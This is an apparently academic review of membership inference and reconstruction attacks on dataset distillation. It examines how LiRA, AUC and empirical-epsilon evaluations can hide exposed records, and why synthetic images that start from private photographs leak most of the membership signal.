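Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92 per cent test accuracy, and it was right 60 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48 per cent were members, worse than guessing. Every image in the 1 per cent with the highest loss was a non-member. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but recognising them rarely harms anyone. It fails on members because some images are so easy that any decent classifier has a low loss on them, whether or not it trained on them.

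LiRA corrects for this by asking how models usually respond to the particular record. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many datasets from the same source, so that each record is in about half of them, and train a model on each by the defender's own procedure. These are the shadow models. If the defender distills, the attacker has to distill every one of these datasets too.
2. For the record in question, take each shadow model's probability $p$ for the true label and convert it to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds.
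3. Fit one bell curve to the log-odds from the shadow models that had the record, and another to those from the models that did not.
4. Compute the log-odds $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ from the model under attack, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

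5. Guess "member" if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold.

LiRA converts probabilities to log-odds because probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, while their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. Fitting a bell curve requires estimating only a mean and a variance, so LiRA needs few shadow models. With 400 times fewer models, it matched an attack that estimated the distributions without assuming a shape.

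For example, suppose the attacker has an ordinary image of a frog and an odd one of a ship on dry land. Shadow models give the frog average log-odds of 6.5 when trained with it and 6.0 when trained without it. For the ship, the averages are 1.0 and −2.0. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The model under attack gives the frog a probability of 99.8 per cent (log-odds 6.2) and the ship 70 per cent (log-odds 0.85).

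The frog's loss is 0.002 and the ship's is 0.36, so a loss threshold would pick the frog as more likely to be a member. LiRA gives the frog a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which is no evidence either way. It gives the ship a ratio of about 57, because a model trained without the ship would rarely have such a low loss on it.

Even so, an attacker who accepts only one false accusation in a thousand would not call the ship a member. Among models trained without the ship, one in a thousand gives it log-odds above 1.09, or a probability of about 75 per cent. The attacker has to set the threshold there, and 70 per cent is just below it. This attacker would detect the ship in about 46 per cent of the models trained with it.

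The likelihood ratio test detects at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This holds only among tests that use the same evidence, which in LiRA is the model's probability for one label. LiRA remains the usual benchmark, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the best attack at very low false positive rates among those that only query the model.

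The compute needed for shadow models limits how thoroughly anyone can test distillation. Dong and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for distribution matching but only 64 for a slower method, KIP, which replaces the trained network with a kernel formula. They did not run LiRA on gradient matching because it would have taken too long.

### Why averages hide the leak

Carlini, Chien and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05 per cent of the time on any user. Both are 50.05 per cent accurate overall, even though attack B is useless and attack A reveals whether each person in the 0.1 per cent was in the training data.

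Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. It has the same weakness as accuracy. If a method exposes a share $s$ of its members completely and protects the rest perfectly, the best attack has an AUC of $\frac12 + \frac{s}{2}$.

When 2 per cent of members are exposed, the attack's accuracy and AUC are both at most 0.51, which most readers would take for chance. The true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 per cent shows the exposure more clearly. This is the share of members the attack finds while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of non-members. Guessing would find 0.1 per cent of members, and the attack finds 2.1 per cent, about twenty times as many.

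On real models, the choice of metric changes which attacks look dangerous. Against their CIFAR-10 classifiers, Carlini, Chien and colleagues measured an accuracy of 59.4 per cent for the loss threshold and 63.8 per cent for LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, however, the loss threshold identified no members, while LiRA identified 8.4 per cent of them. An earlier attack identified 2.2 per cent despite an accuracy of only 53.5 per cent, because its confident predictions were only about outliers.

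*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. Anyone with the model and its training data can compute this ratio without running an attack, so it can serve as a warning sign that takes less computation than LiRA. But the ratio uses average losses, so a few badly exposed records would hardly change it.

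### The 2022 dispute

The dispute over *Privacy for Free* shows how much the choice of population matters. Dong and colleagues distilled a private dataset, made up of half the CIFAR-10 training images, by distribution matching from random noise, and trained a classifier on the result. They then ran a loss-threshold attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the attack's average advantage was 1.06 per cent, with a spread of 1.20. Its advantage was 92.80 per cent against unprotected classifiers trained on a random subset of the real images, so distillation seemed to have removed almost the whole leak.

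However, the two figures come from different tests. For the random subset, Dong and colleagues scored the attacker only on the images in the subset and an equal number of private images left out of it. They disclosed that they "vary a little bit the attack setting", and used the same setting for distilled sets that started from private images, where distribution matching scored 64.20 per cent. The 1.06 per cent is in a separate table, next to a generative model that also scored around zero. The result looked striking because of the comparison between 92.80 in one table and 1.06 in the other.

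Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack on the random subset, this time scoring the attacker on all 50,000 images, as in the test of distribution matching. The attacker's advantage fell from 92.8 to 1.6 per cent.

The classifier had not become safer. The 500 real images it had trained on made up half of the images in the first test but only 1 per cent of the 50,000 in the second. Another 24,500 private images had never reached the model, so no attack could distinguish them from non-members, and the attacker could only guess. The scores differed because the share of images that the model had trained on differed between the tests, which is a base-rate error.

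It is possible to work out the highest score the second test allows. Let $s$ be the share of members that the model trained on, and suppose the attacker recognises all of them. The other members look exactly like non-members, so if the attacker flags a fraction $f$ of non-members, the same fraction of these members gets flagged too. The advantage is therefore

$$\underbrace{s + (1-s)f}_{\text{members flagged}} \;-\; \underbrace{f}_{\text{non-members flagged}} \;=\; s(1-f) \;\le\; s.$$

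The ceiling equals the share of members used, and the attacker reaches it by flagging nothing but the images the model trained on.

Carlini and colleagues state that the ceiling is 2 per cent when the model uses 1 per cent of the members. By this derivation, the ceiling would be 1 per cent, which their own measurement of 1.6 per cent could exceed only by luck. An appendix by Dong and colleagues explains the discrepancy by pairing the distillation ratio of 0.01 with 50 images per class. Each class had 5,000 images, but only 2,500 were members in this test, so 50 images are 1 per cent of the class and 2 per cent of its members. The 2 per cent ceiling is therefore correct for the experiment, and the "1 per cent" is a share of all the images, not just the members.

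A score of 1.6 out of a possible 2 indicates a serious leak. If the attacker made no false accusations, it corresponds to identifying 400 of the 500 people whose photographs the model trained on. The original figure indicates a leak of nearly the same size, because an advantage of 92.8 per cent on the images in the subset, multiplied by their 2 per cent share of members, is 1.9 per cent.

Sending 500 raw photographs scores 1.6, so distribution matching's score of 1.06, with a spread of 1.20, is no evidence that distillation protects anyone. The score also doesn't show that distillation leaks as much as the raw photographs. Carlini and colleagues claim only that the difference is not statistically significant. The two methods may also spread the risk differently, since a random subset exposes 500 people fully and the other 24,500 not at all.

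Dong and colleagues also ran LiRA against distribution matching from noise, and reported that every AUC was below 0.51. Releasing a random 2 per cent of the members' raw records could not produce an AUC above 0.51 either. Their results at the smallest false positive rates they could measure are better evidence. There, the attack found members at about the same rate as it wrongly flagged non-members, whereas with a raw subset it should have found members at a clearly higher rate. But these rates are for the whole population, so a handful of exposed records could go unnoticed.

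### An epsilon read off a curve

Dong and colleagues went on to convert their attack results into a privacy parameter. If an algorithm is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ (and $\delta = 0$), no attack can have a TPR of more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its FPR. Rearranged, this gives

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The reported empirical epsilon for distribution matching on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, was 2.30, which corresponds to an attack that flags members ten times as often as non-members. It appeared in a table next to generators with formal guarantees of $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 2$. Classifiers trained on the distilled images reached 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 52 to 55 per cent for those trained on the same number of images from the generators. Distillation therefore seemed far more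 useful at a similar level of privacy.

An attack gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$, which a better attack can raise, while a formal guarantee gives an upper limit. An empirical 2.30 means that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.30, and a proven 10 means that it is at most 10, so the two can't be ranked. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that their figure, which summarizes how one attack performed, was not the real budget, but they defended the comparison by treating attacks that query the model as the only threat.

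The empirical epsilon may not be a reliable lower limit on the true epsilon. Suppose that at its strictest threshold an attack flags ten of 30,000 members and one of 30,000 non-members. The ratio is ten, so the empirical epsilon is ln 10, or 2.30. With three flagged non-members it would be 1.20, and with none it would be infinite. Carlini and colleagues object that reading one point off a curve from a single run gives no statistical confidence, and note that earlier auditing work used 95 per cent confidence limits.

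Averaging over the population can also hide people who have no protection. Suppose an attack is always right about an identifiable tenth of the dataset and tosses a coin for everyone else. It flags 55 per cent of members and 45 per cent of non-members, a ratio of 1.22, so the empirical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A formal guarantee of 0.2 would protect everyone strongly, but here the attack exposes a tenth of the people completely. For distribution matching, the experiment comparing a class of one image with a class of two had already shown that no small $\varepsilon$ can hold for every dataset.

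### Two other early tests

Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022), in *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, tested FRePo, a performance-matching method, on MNIST handwritten digits. They distilled 10,000 private images into 500 and ran five standard attacks on classifiers trained on the distilled images. The attacks' AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.53, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for classifiers trained on all the private images. They concluded that distilled data contain little information about which records were in the private data.

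Their table also has a row for classifiers trained on a random subset of real images of the same size, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55. Five hundred images are 5 per cent of the 10,000 members, so even an attack that recognised every image in the subset could reach only 0.525. Some of the measured scores are higher, which suggests that something besides membership affects them by a few hundredths. One possible cause is a slight difference between MNIST's training images, which served as members, and its test images, which served as non-members. Because classifiers trained on real images score as well as those trained on distilled ones, the test can't show that distillation protects privacy. FRePo was more accurate, at 98.5 per cent against 96.8 for the subset.

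Chen, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation*, suspected that the results looked good because the private datasets were much larger than the distilled ones. They kept the distilled set at ten images per class and varied the number of private CIFAR-10 images used to make it. The table below gives their AUCs for distribution matching starting from random noise. The last column gives the highest AUC an attacker could get if the client had sent ten unaltered private images per class, assuming the attacker is scored on all the private images.

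| Private images per class | Synthetic images as a share of these | AUC, distribution matching | Highest AUC, ten raw images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 75.1% | 62.5% |
| 80 | 12.5% | 63.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 5% | 55.2% | 52.5% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 52.4% | 51.3% |

In every row, the classifier trained on distilled images leaked more about membership than one trained on ten raw images could have. The ten distilled images draw on the records of all forty or all four hundred people, so any of those records can influence them, while ten raw images can expose only ten people. By this measure, blending spreads the leakage over more people without reducing the total.

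Each AUC exceeds 50 by close to the share in the second column: 25.1 points for 25 per cent, 13.6 for 12.5, 5.2 for 5 and 2.4 for 2.5. This is the $m/n$ scaling in the proof by Dong and colleagues, and it suggests that a record in a larger class is harder to detect on average. Four results from one attack aren't enough to establish a general rule, but they explain why studies with thousands of images per class found scores near chance. Classes are smaller in federated learning. In the FedDM experiment on CIFAR-10, a client had about 550 images in each of its classes on average, which is close to the last row. A client's rarest classes could be much smaller.

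The highest AUC in the benchmark was 98.07 per cent, for a gradient-matching method called IDC that started from private images, with 40 of them per class. IDC packs four reduced pictures into each synthetic image, so its ten synthetic images per class had room for all 40 originals. For distribution matching with 80 private images per class, the AUC rose with the number of classes, from about 50 per cent with two classes to 53 with five and 63 with ten. Chen, Geng and colleagues attribute this to the longer list of probabilities that a model with more classes returns, which gives the attacker more information.

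One study concluded that distillation cannot help prevent membership inference. Its results support only the narrower claim that any average protection depends on having many records per synthetic image. Because the study reported only AUCs, even the scores near 52 per cent don't show that the most exposed people are protected.

### Testing the most exposed records

Measuring attacks at a low false positive rate only partly fixes the problem with averages, because the tester still pools the guesses about everyone. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a "name and shame" defence, an algorithm that announces whether one fixed person is in the dataset and reveals nothing else. No attack on it can push the true positive rate above the false positive rate by more than one divided by the number of records tested.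 With 50,000 records, the defence passes any test on the pooled population, even though the person it names has no privacy.

They then measured how much the risk varies between images in ordinary training, without distillation. Pooled over all of CIFAR-10, LiRA detected 4 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They also measured this detection rate for each image separately, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data, and it reached 99.9 per cent for the most vulnerable image. The images most at risk were mislabelled ones, such as people labelled "truck", and ambiguous or atypical ones, such as a boat on land.

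Few researchers can train 20,000 models, especially if each one needs its own distillation. Aerni and colleagues therefore plant canaries, unusual records that stand in for the most vulnerable real ones, and score the attack only on these. Their canaries are images with randomly chosen wrong labels. A canary must not help the model fit the other canaries, or the model would learn a shared pattern instead of memorising each case. If a tester planted 500 images of boats on land, the model could learn that boats appear on land, whereas random wrong labels have no pattern to learn. With 500 such mislabelled canaries and 64 models, the results came close to those for the single most vulnerable image. The 500 most vulnerable real images would have given only 63 per cent, because the risk falls steeply after the first few.

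Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, applied this design to distillation. They chose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to audit, gave these images wrong labels, and put the other 49,500 in every private dataset. They trained 32 shadow models and included each audited image in the private data of 16. They followed a procedure in which each model in turn serves as the victim and the attacker learns from the other 31.

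With 500 audited images and 32 models, each image gives 16 trials as a member and 16 as a non-member, or 8,000 of each in total. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent allows 8 false alarms, which is few but enough to make the measurement possible. An attacker guessing at random would also flag about 8 of the 8,000 member trials, give or take about four. A true positive rate of 0.2 per cent, or 16 trials, is therefore hard to tell from chance, but a rate of 1 per cent is not. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because the trials reuse the same images and models.

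Zhao and Zhang also criticise earlier studies for testing weak classifiers, with about 60 per cent accuracy. They aimed for around 80 per cent, and to reach it they distilled 1,000 images per class, or 20 per cent of the original number. A FedDM client sends only ten per class, so their results can't be applied directly to small distilled sets. Their scores ranged from near chance to 18 per cent, depending mainly on whether the synthetic images had started as private records.

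The choice of canary is also open to question. Aerni and colleagues warn that which records are most vulnerable depends on the defence, and that finding strong canaries for a given method is still an unsolved problem. Mislabelled images work well as canaries against ordinary training because a network has to memorise their labels. Distribution matching uses untrained networks, and it uses labels only to decide which images to average together. A cat labelled "dog" is therefore one slightly unusual image in the dog average, and a photograph with extreme pixel values might shift that average more. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that stronger canaries than theirs may exist.

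### The attacker who sees only the classifier

In all of these tests, the attacker queries a classifier trained on the distilled set and never sees the set itself, although Dong and colleagues define their threat as an honest-but-curious server that has both. Carlini and colleagues point out that both sides' attacks used only the model.

The difference probably favours the server. Every training run starts from different random weights, which adds noise that can hide the small effect of one record. A server with the distilled set can train a hundred classifiers on it and average their responses to the record, reducing this noise about tenfold. It can also compare the record with the synthetic images directly, and LiRA could use this comparison as its score in place of the log-odds. Aerni and colleagues similarly argue that when a defence has several stages, as distillation does, a generic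 attack on the end product may miss what an earlier stage memorised.

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues measured an example with a different kind of synthetic data. They trained a generative adversarial network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained classifiers on the faces it produced. The loss attack on these classifiers had an advantage of between −0.8 and −0.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. When the attacker had the generator itself, the advantage was 23 per cent.

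## Synthetic samples that start from private records

In Zhao and Zhang's tests, distilled sets that started from private photographs leaked up to a hundred times as much as sets that started from noise or public images. The client chooses the starting point before distillation begins, and the optimiser may do little to reduce the resulting leakage.

### What distillation leaves in place

Before optimising its synthetic images, a client can fill them with private records picked at random from each class, random noise, or images from a public collection that resembles its own data. Zhao and Zhang used CINIC-10 as the public collection, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs. They took 1,000 images for each of the ten classes and left out any that also appear in CIFAR-10.

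In the linear version of distribution matching, distillation only adds the same correction to every starting image, so an image that starts as a private photograph ends as that photograph plus the correction.

The correction is the gap between the average of the class and the average of the starting images. Suppose $m$ of a class's $n$ records, chosen at random, serve as starting images, and a pixel has standard deviation $\sigma$ across the class. The typical correction at that pixel is then

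$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}}.$$

For a class of 5,000 with $\sigma = 0.25$, the typical change in a pixel from its starting value is about 20 of the 256 brightness levels with ten starting images, but fewer than 2 with a thousand. Dong and colleagues say this is why distribution matching produces more realistic images as the number per class grows. A client that sends a large distilled set is therefore sending near-copies of its private photographs.

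The correction is also easy to undo. Because it is the same for every image, subtracting one finished image from another gives the exact difference between two private records:

$$s_i^{*} - s_j^{*} = x_i - x_j.$$

Anyone who already has one of the starting records can work out the correction and remove it from all the others.

Neural network extractors move the images further, by varying amounts, so the formula describes only the simplest case. Researchers have to attack the synthetic images to find out how much of a record remains in practice.

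### Why people start from private records

Optimising from noise is slow and often gives poor results. For distribution matching, Zhao and Zhang ran 100,000 steps from noise and 30,000 from private records, with a learning rate five times higher for noise. A classifier trained on the samples that started from noise still reached only 72.52 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.33 per cent for those that started from private records. With gradient matching and trajectory matching, accuracy from noise was so poor that they did not report it.

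Other kinds of distillation also lose accuracy when they start from random values instead of real images. *Parameterizing Dataset Distillation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) builds each synthetic image from small coloured blobs, and its method reached 76.4 per cent accuracy from real images and 62.2 per cent from a random start. Random blobs are tiny and far apart, and the optimiser gets no useful gradient from the gaps, so the random start needed a warm-up stage that spread the blobs into one solid colour. In distillation without labels, *Boost Self-Supervised Dataset Distillation via Parameterization, Predefined Augmentation, and Approximation* (2025) reports accuracy of about 22 per cent from noise and 31 per cent from real images.

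Starting from real images also helps on ImageNet. SRe2L, which recovers synthetic images from a trained classifier, normally starts from noise, but *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) found that starting from real images consistently improved its results. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) gives speed as its reason for using real images.

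In large distilled sets, the starting photographs may account for most of the accuracy. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching*, compared distilled sets with random real photographs on CIFAR-10. With ten images per class, real photographs gave 31.0 per cent accuracy and sets distilled by distribution matching gave 48.9. With 1,000 per class, the figures were 78.4 and 78.8. At that size, distillation gained almost nothing over sending real photographs, so a client that cares only about accuracy has little reason to distill.

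### The 2022 attack on starting records

Dong and colleagues excluded the starting records from their privacy bound, and their experiments showed that these records remained exposed. When distribution matching on CIFAR-10 started from private images, with one synthetic image for every hundred private ones, the loss-threshold attack had an advantage of 64.20 per cent, so it was right about 82 per cent of the time. Its advantage on unaltered photographs was 92.80 per cent, so distillation reduced the leakage but left most of it.

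As in the test on unaltered photographs, the attacker was scored only on members. The result therefore shows how far the starting records stand out from the other private records, but not whether an attacker could tell those other records from non-members.

The score rose with the size of the distilled set, from 49.80 per cent at a ratio of 0.2 per cent to 64.20 at 1 per cent and 68.20 at 2 per cent. This fits the formula, in which larger sets move less, although each of the last two scores is within the other's spread. Gradient matching scored 56.60 at the 1 per cent ratio. KIP, the kernel method, scored around 50.

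On FashionMNIST, the distilled images leaked more than the raw ones, with an attack advantage of 83.67 per cent against 21.00 per cent, so optimising a private record does not always make it harder to detect. Dong and colleagues suspected that the synthetic versions of these greyscale images contain additional features that networks easily memorise.

One suggestion is to start from records that are hard to infer, meaning records whose presence in the training data hardly changes a model's outputs. But in Zhao and Zhang's experiment on core-set selection, some records that were very safe when a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 became much easier to detect when they were among 20,000 images selected for a smaller training set. A record that looks safe among 5,000 others may likewise be exposed in a distilled set of fifty, so the client would have to test its candidates on models trained on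 the distilled set.

### Accuracy and leakage by starting point

Zhao and Zhang measured both accuracy and leakage, with 1,000 synthetic images per class. They tested two versions of trajectory matching, the original MTT and the later DATM by Guo and colleagues. In DATM, the stages of training to match depend on the size of the distilled set. The last column gives the TPR at 0.1% FPR for mislabelled canaries, where guessing would score 0.1 per cent. A dash means accuracy was too low for the set to be useful.

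| Method | Starting images | Test accuracy | Canaries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching | Public | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.43% | 17.74% |
| Gradient matching | Noise or public | – | – |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Private | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Noise | – | – |
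| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Public | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | Private | 84.54% | 1.29% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | Noise or public | – | – |

For distribution matching, replacing private images with public ones cut detection a hundredfold and lowered accuracy by 9.3 points. Replacing them with noise lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. Detection was too close to chance in both cases for the difference in leakage between them to mean much.

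The two low scores in the table have different causes, and neither is good evidence of protection, although trajectory matching looks much safer than the other methods even when it starts from private images.

### A fifth of the records, nearly all of the leak

Roughly 20 per cent of the private records, 1,000 of about 5,000, serve as starting images. Some canaries were among them, such as a cat labelled "dog" that became the starting point for a synthetic dog. Zhao and Zhang scored these canaries separately from those that were in the private data but were not starting images. If 20 per cent of canaries are starting images, the overall detection rate should be 0.2 times the first column of figures below plus 0.8 times the second.

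| Method | Starting canaries | Other canaries | Expected total | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 88.89% | 0.16% | 17.9% | 18.02% |
| Gradient matching | 88.70% | 0.09% | 17.8% | 17.74% |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | 7.02% | 0.11% | 1.5% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching (DATM) | 36.05% | 0.24% | 7.4% | 1.29% |

The sum works for three of the four methods. For distribution matching, the starting records account for about 99 per cent of all detections, and the attack does hardly better than guessing on the other records.

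For DATM, the expected total is almost six times the measured one. The two agree only if about 3 per cent of the canaries, or some 230 of the 8,000 member trials, were starting images. The way DATM selects its starting images probably explains the gap. Guo and colleagues start only from real images that a network trained on the private data classifies correctly, and *Enhancing Dataset Distillation via Label Inconsistency Elimination and Learning Pattern Refinement* (2024) describes the same selection. A mislabelled canary passes this filter only if the network has memorised its wrong label. Zhao and Zhang found that networks do not memorise the canaries early in training, so the filter would reject most of them.

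Zhao and Zhang describe picking private starting images at random and do not say that they kept the filter for DATM, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the 1.29 per cent is low because the test covered very few of the records at risk. DATM still starts from thousands of correctly labelled private photographs, which the test did not audit. The 36.05 per cent better indicates the risk to a record that DATM does start from, though the few canaries that passed the filter are unusual because the network had already memorised them.

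MTT's low score has a different explanation, since its canaries were used as starting images at the expected rate and the attack still found only 7 per cent of them. Zhao and Zhang suggest that trajectory matching acts as an unusual kind of augmentation, in which the classifier memorises an altered version of a photograph and then responds to the original much as it would to an unseen image. The synthetic images were still visibly copies of private ones. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a membership attack aimed at trajectory-matched sets, including those made by MTT and DATM, which is another reason to distrust a low score from a single attack.

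Zhao and Zhang conclude that the risk comes mainly from the starting images and hardly at all from the optimisation. They point out that distribution matching never trains its networks, gradient matching trains them only briefly, and trajectory matching uses stages of training before the networks have memorised the canaries. The near-chance scores for the other canaries support this conclusion for mislabelled records in classes of 5,000. They are weaker evidence about correctly labelled records that look unusual, or about small classes, where the study by Chen, Geng and colleagues found leakage even when the synthetic images started as noise.

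### Who bears the risk

The overall score of 18 per cent does not match any one person's risk, because a canary among the starting images had an 89 per cent chance of detection and any other canary had almost none. When the client picks the starting images at random, everyone has the same one-in-five chance of being picked, but those picked then carry nearly all the risk and are unlikely to know it.

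Smaller distilled sets expose fewer people, but they also make the exposure harder to see in an overall score. Suppose a client sends ten images per class, each starting from one of the 5,000 private records in that class. If the detection rates stayed the same, the overall score would be $0.002 \times 88.89 + 0.998 \times 0.16 \approx 0.34$ per cent, close to chance. Yet 100 people across the ten classes would still be almost fully exposed. A tester would have to report the score for the starting records separately to show this.

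The share of people at risk depends on how many records a client has in each class. In the FedDM experiment by Xiong and colleagues, with about 550 private and ten synthetic images per class, fewer than 2 per cent of a client's records would be starting images in any one round. But if the client picked new starting images each round, about 31 per cent of the class would have been used after 20 rounds. In a class with ten records, all of them could be starting images in the first round.

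The selection rule also affects who is exposed. Zhao and Zhang compared random core-set selection with a rule that prefers images the model tends to forget during training. Random selection included about 40 per cent of the mislabelled canaries, while the forgetting rule included 74 per cent and made the final model both more accurate and leakier. DATM's filter would have the opposite effect, shifting the risk from odd records to typical ones. In FedSD2C, a federated method that Zhang, Liu and Wang (2024) present in *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication*, each client starts from the most informative patches of its real images and perturbs them before distilling. Informative records may also be distinctive, so a rule that improves accuracy can concentrate the risk on people who are easy to recognise.

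### What the alternatives cost

Starting from public images worked best with MTT, where it lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. But Zhao and Zhang ran 20,000 optimisation steps from public images, compared with 1,500 from private ones, and the whole procedure took about 40 times as long as training a classifier directly on the private data. That much computation might be acceptable for a hospital but is too much for a phone.

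CINIC-10 is an unusually good substitute for CIFAR-10, since it has the same ten classes and image size. Even so, gradient matching and DATM failed with CINIC-10. A clinic with scans of a rare tumour may find no public images of it and have to start from scans of something else. Zhao and Zhang did not test how accuracy falls as the public images become less similar to the private ones.

A client can also start from summary statistics of its data. In *Boost Self-Supervised Dataset Distillation*, starting from the images' principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between them, gave 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 31 per cent when starting from real images. With this method, no synthetic image begins as a copy of a record, but the components still depend on the private data, and in a small class a single unusual image could dominate one of them.

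Starting from noise has become a better option since the tests by Zhao and Zhang. In *Dataset Distillation via Drifting*, Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues (2026) used one method to distil ImageNet from both noise and real images. Real images gave better results in all 18 comparisons, by 0.5 to 10.9 points. In one comparison, with 50 images per class and labels from a teacher model, their method reached 52.8 per cent from noise, while none of five rival methods exceeded 44.0 per cent from real images. The gap between noise and real images was smallest with features from MoCo-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. A client with private data would have no such network unless it trained one on that data, and the network could then leak information about the data.

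Their method pulls each synthetic image towards the real ones and pushes the synthetic images apart. A real image's pull falls exponentially with its distance from the synthetic image in feature space, so the nearest few records may largely determine where the synthetic image ends up. Starting from noise prevents the client from sending a lightly edited record, but it does not give the real images the equal weights that the averaging argument requires. The 0.24 per cent that Zhao and Zhang measured for distribution matching from noise may therefore not hold for this method.

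Some federated designs avoid using private photographs as starting images by generating the synthetic images on the server. In *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026), each client uploads a compact summary of its image features, and the server uses it to steer a pretrained generator. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, clients send sums of features for each class, and the server uses them to generate images with differential privacy. A summary without added noise is still exposed to the tracing attacks that work on averages.

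## Resemblance and reconstruction

The server's operator can also look at the distilled images. Defenders of distillation point out that most of them look abstract, while critics point to the ones that look like photographs. Both sides talk about reconstruction, a word researchers use for three different findings that require different evidence and involve different amounts of harm.

### Three meanings of reconstruction

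The weakest evidence of a leak is that a synthetic image looks like some real record. A synthetic horse will look somewhat like at least one of 5,000 private photographs of horses, but it would also look somewhat like one of 5,000 horse photographs from elsewhere. The resemblance points to a leak only if the private match is closer than matches among comparable records the client never had, or if the tester knew beforehand which record the synthetic image came from.

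An attacker may also recover a typical image of a class. In an early attack called MI-Face, the attacker starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels until a classifier assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. The result need not match any training image. A typical image of a truck reveals nothing about any person, but in a face recognition system each class is one person, so a typical image shows that person's face. The tester therefore has to know how many people are in the class and how much their records vary.

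Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a training set such attacks cover in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They recovered as many images as there were training records, matched each to the closest training image of its class, and counted the share of training images with at least one match. For PLGMI, an attack that uses a generator to keep its images realistic, this coverage fell from 60 per cent with 2,000 celebrity photographs to 19 per cent with 20,000. Random matching would have covered about 63 per cent, so with the larger set the recovered images cluster around a minority of the training photographs. They conclude that current attacks mostly capture general information about the training data.

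The most serious finding is the recovery of a particular record by someone who did not have it. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) tests this with an attacker who knows every training record except one. The attacker trains many models, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one, then trains a second network to predict the stand-in from each model's weights. Given the real model's weights, this network outputs an estimate of the missing image. The attack worked on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. This evidence is convincing because the target is fixed before the attack starts, so a lucky match found afterwards cannot count as a success.

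### What the similarity measures miss

The most common measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares two images pixel by pixel. One averages the squared differences to get the mean squared error (MSE) and converts it to decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible pixel value. With values between 0 and 1, a copy that is off by 0.1 at every pixel has an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB. Halving the error adds about 6 dB.

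A guess with no private information can also score well. Suppose each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 across a class. Guessing the class average for every photograph gives an MSE of 0.0625, or 12 dB. Guessing another real photograph from the class doubles the MSE and gives 9 dB, so the blurry average scores higher even though it contains nothing specific to the target. A perfect copy of the target with every pixel brightened by 0.25 also scores only 12 dB, although anyone would recognise it.

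The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results. For two windows $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. SSIM tolerates a change of brightness better than PSNR does, but it still compares the same positions in both images, so a mirrored portrait can score low.

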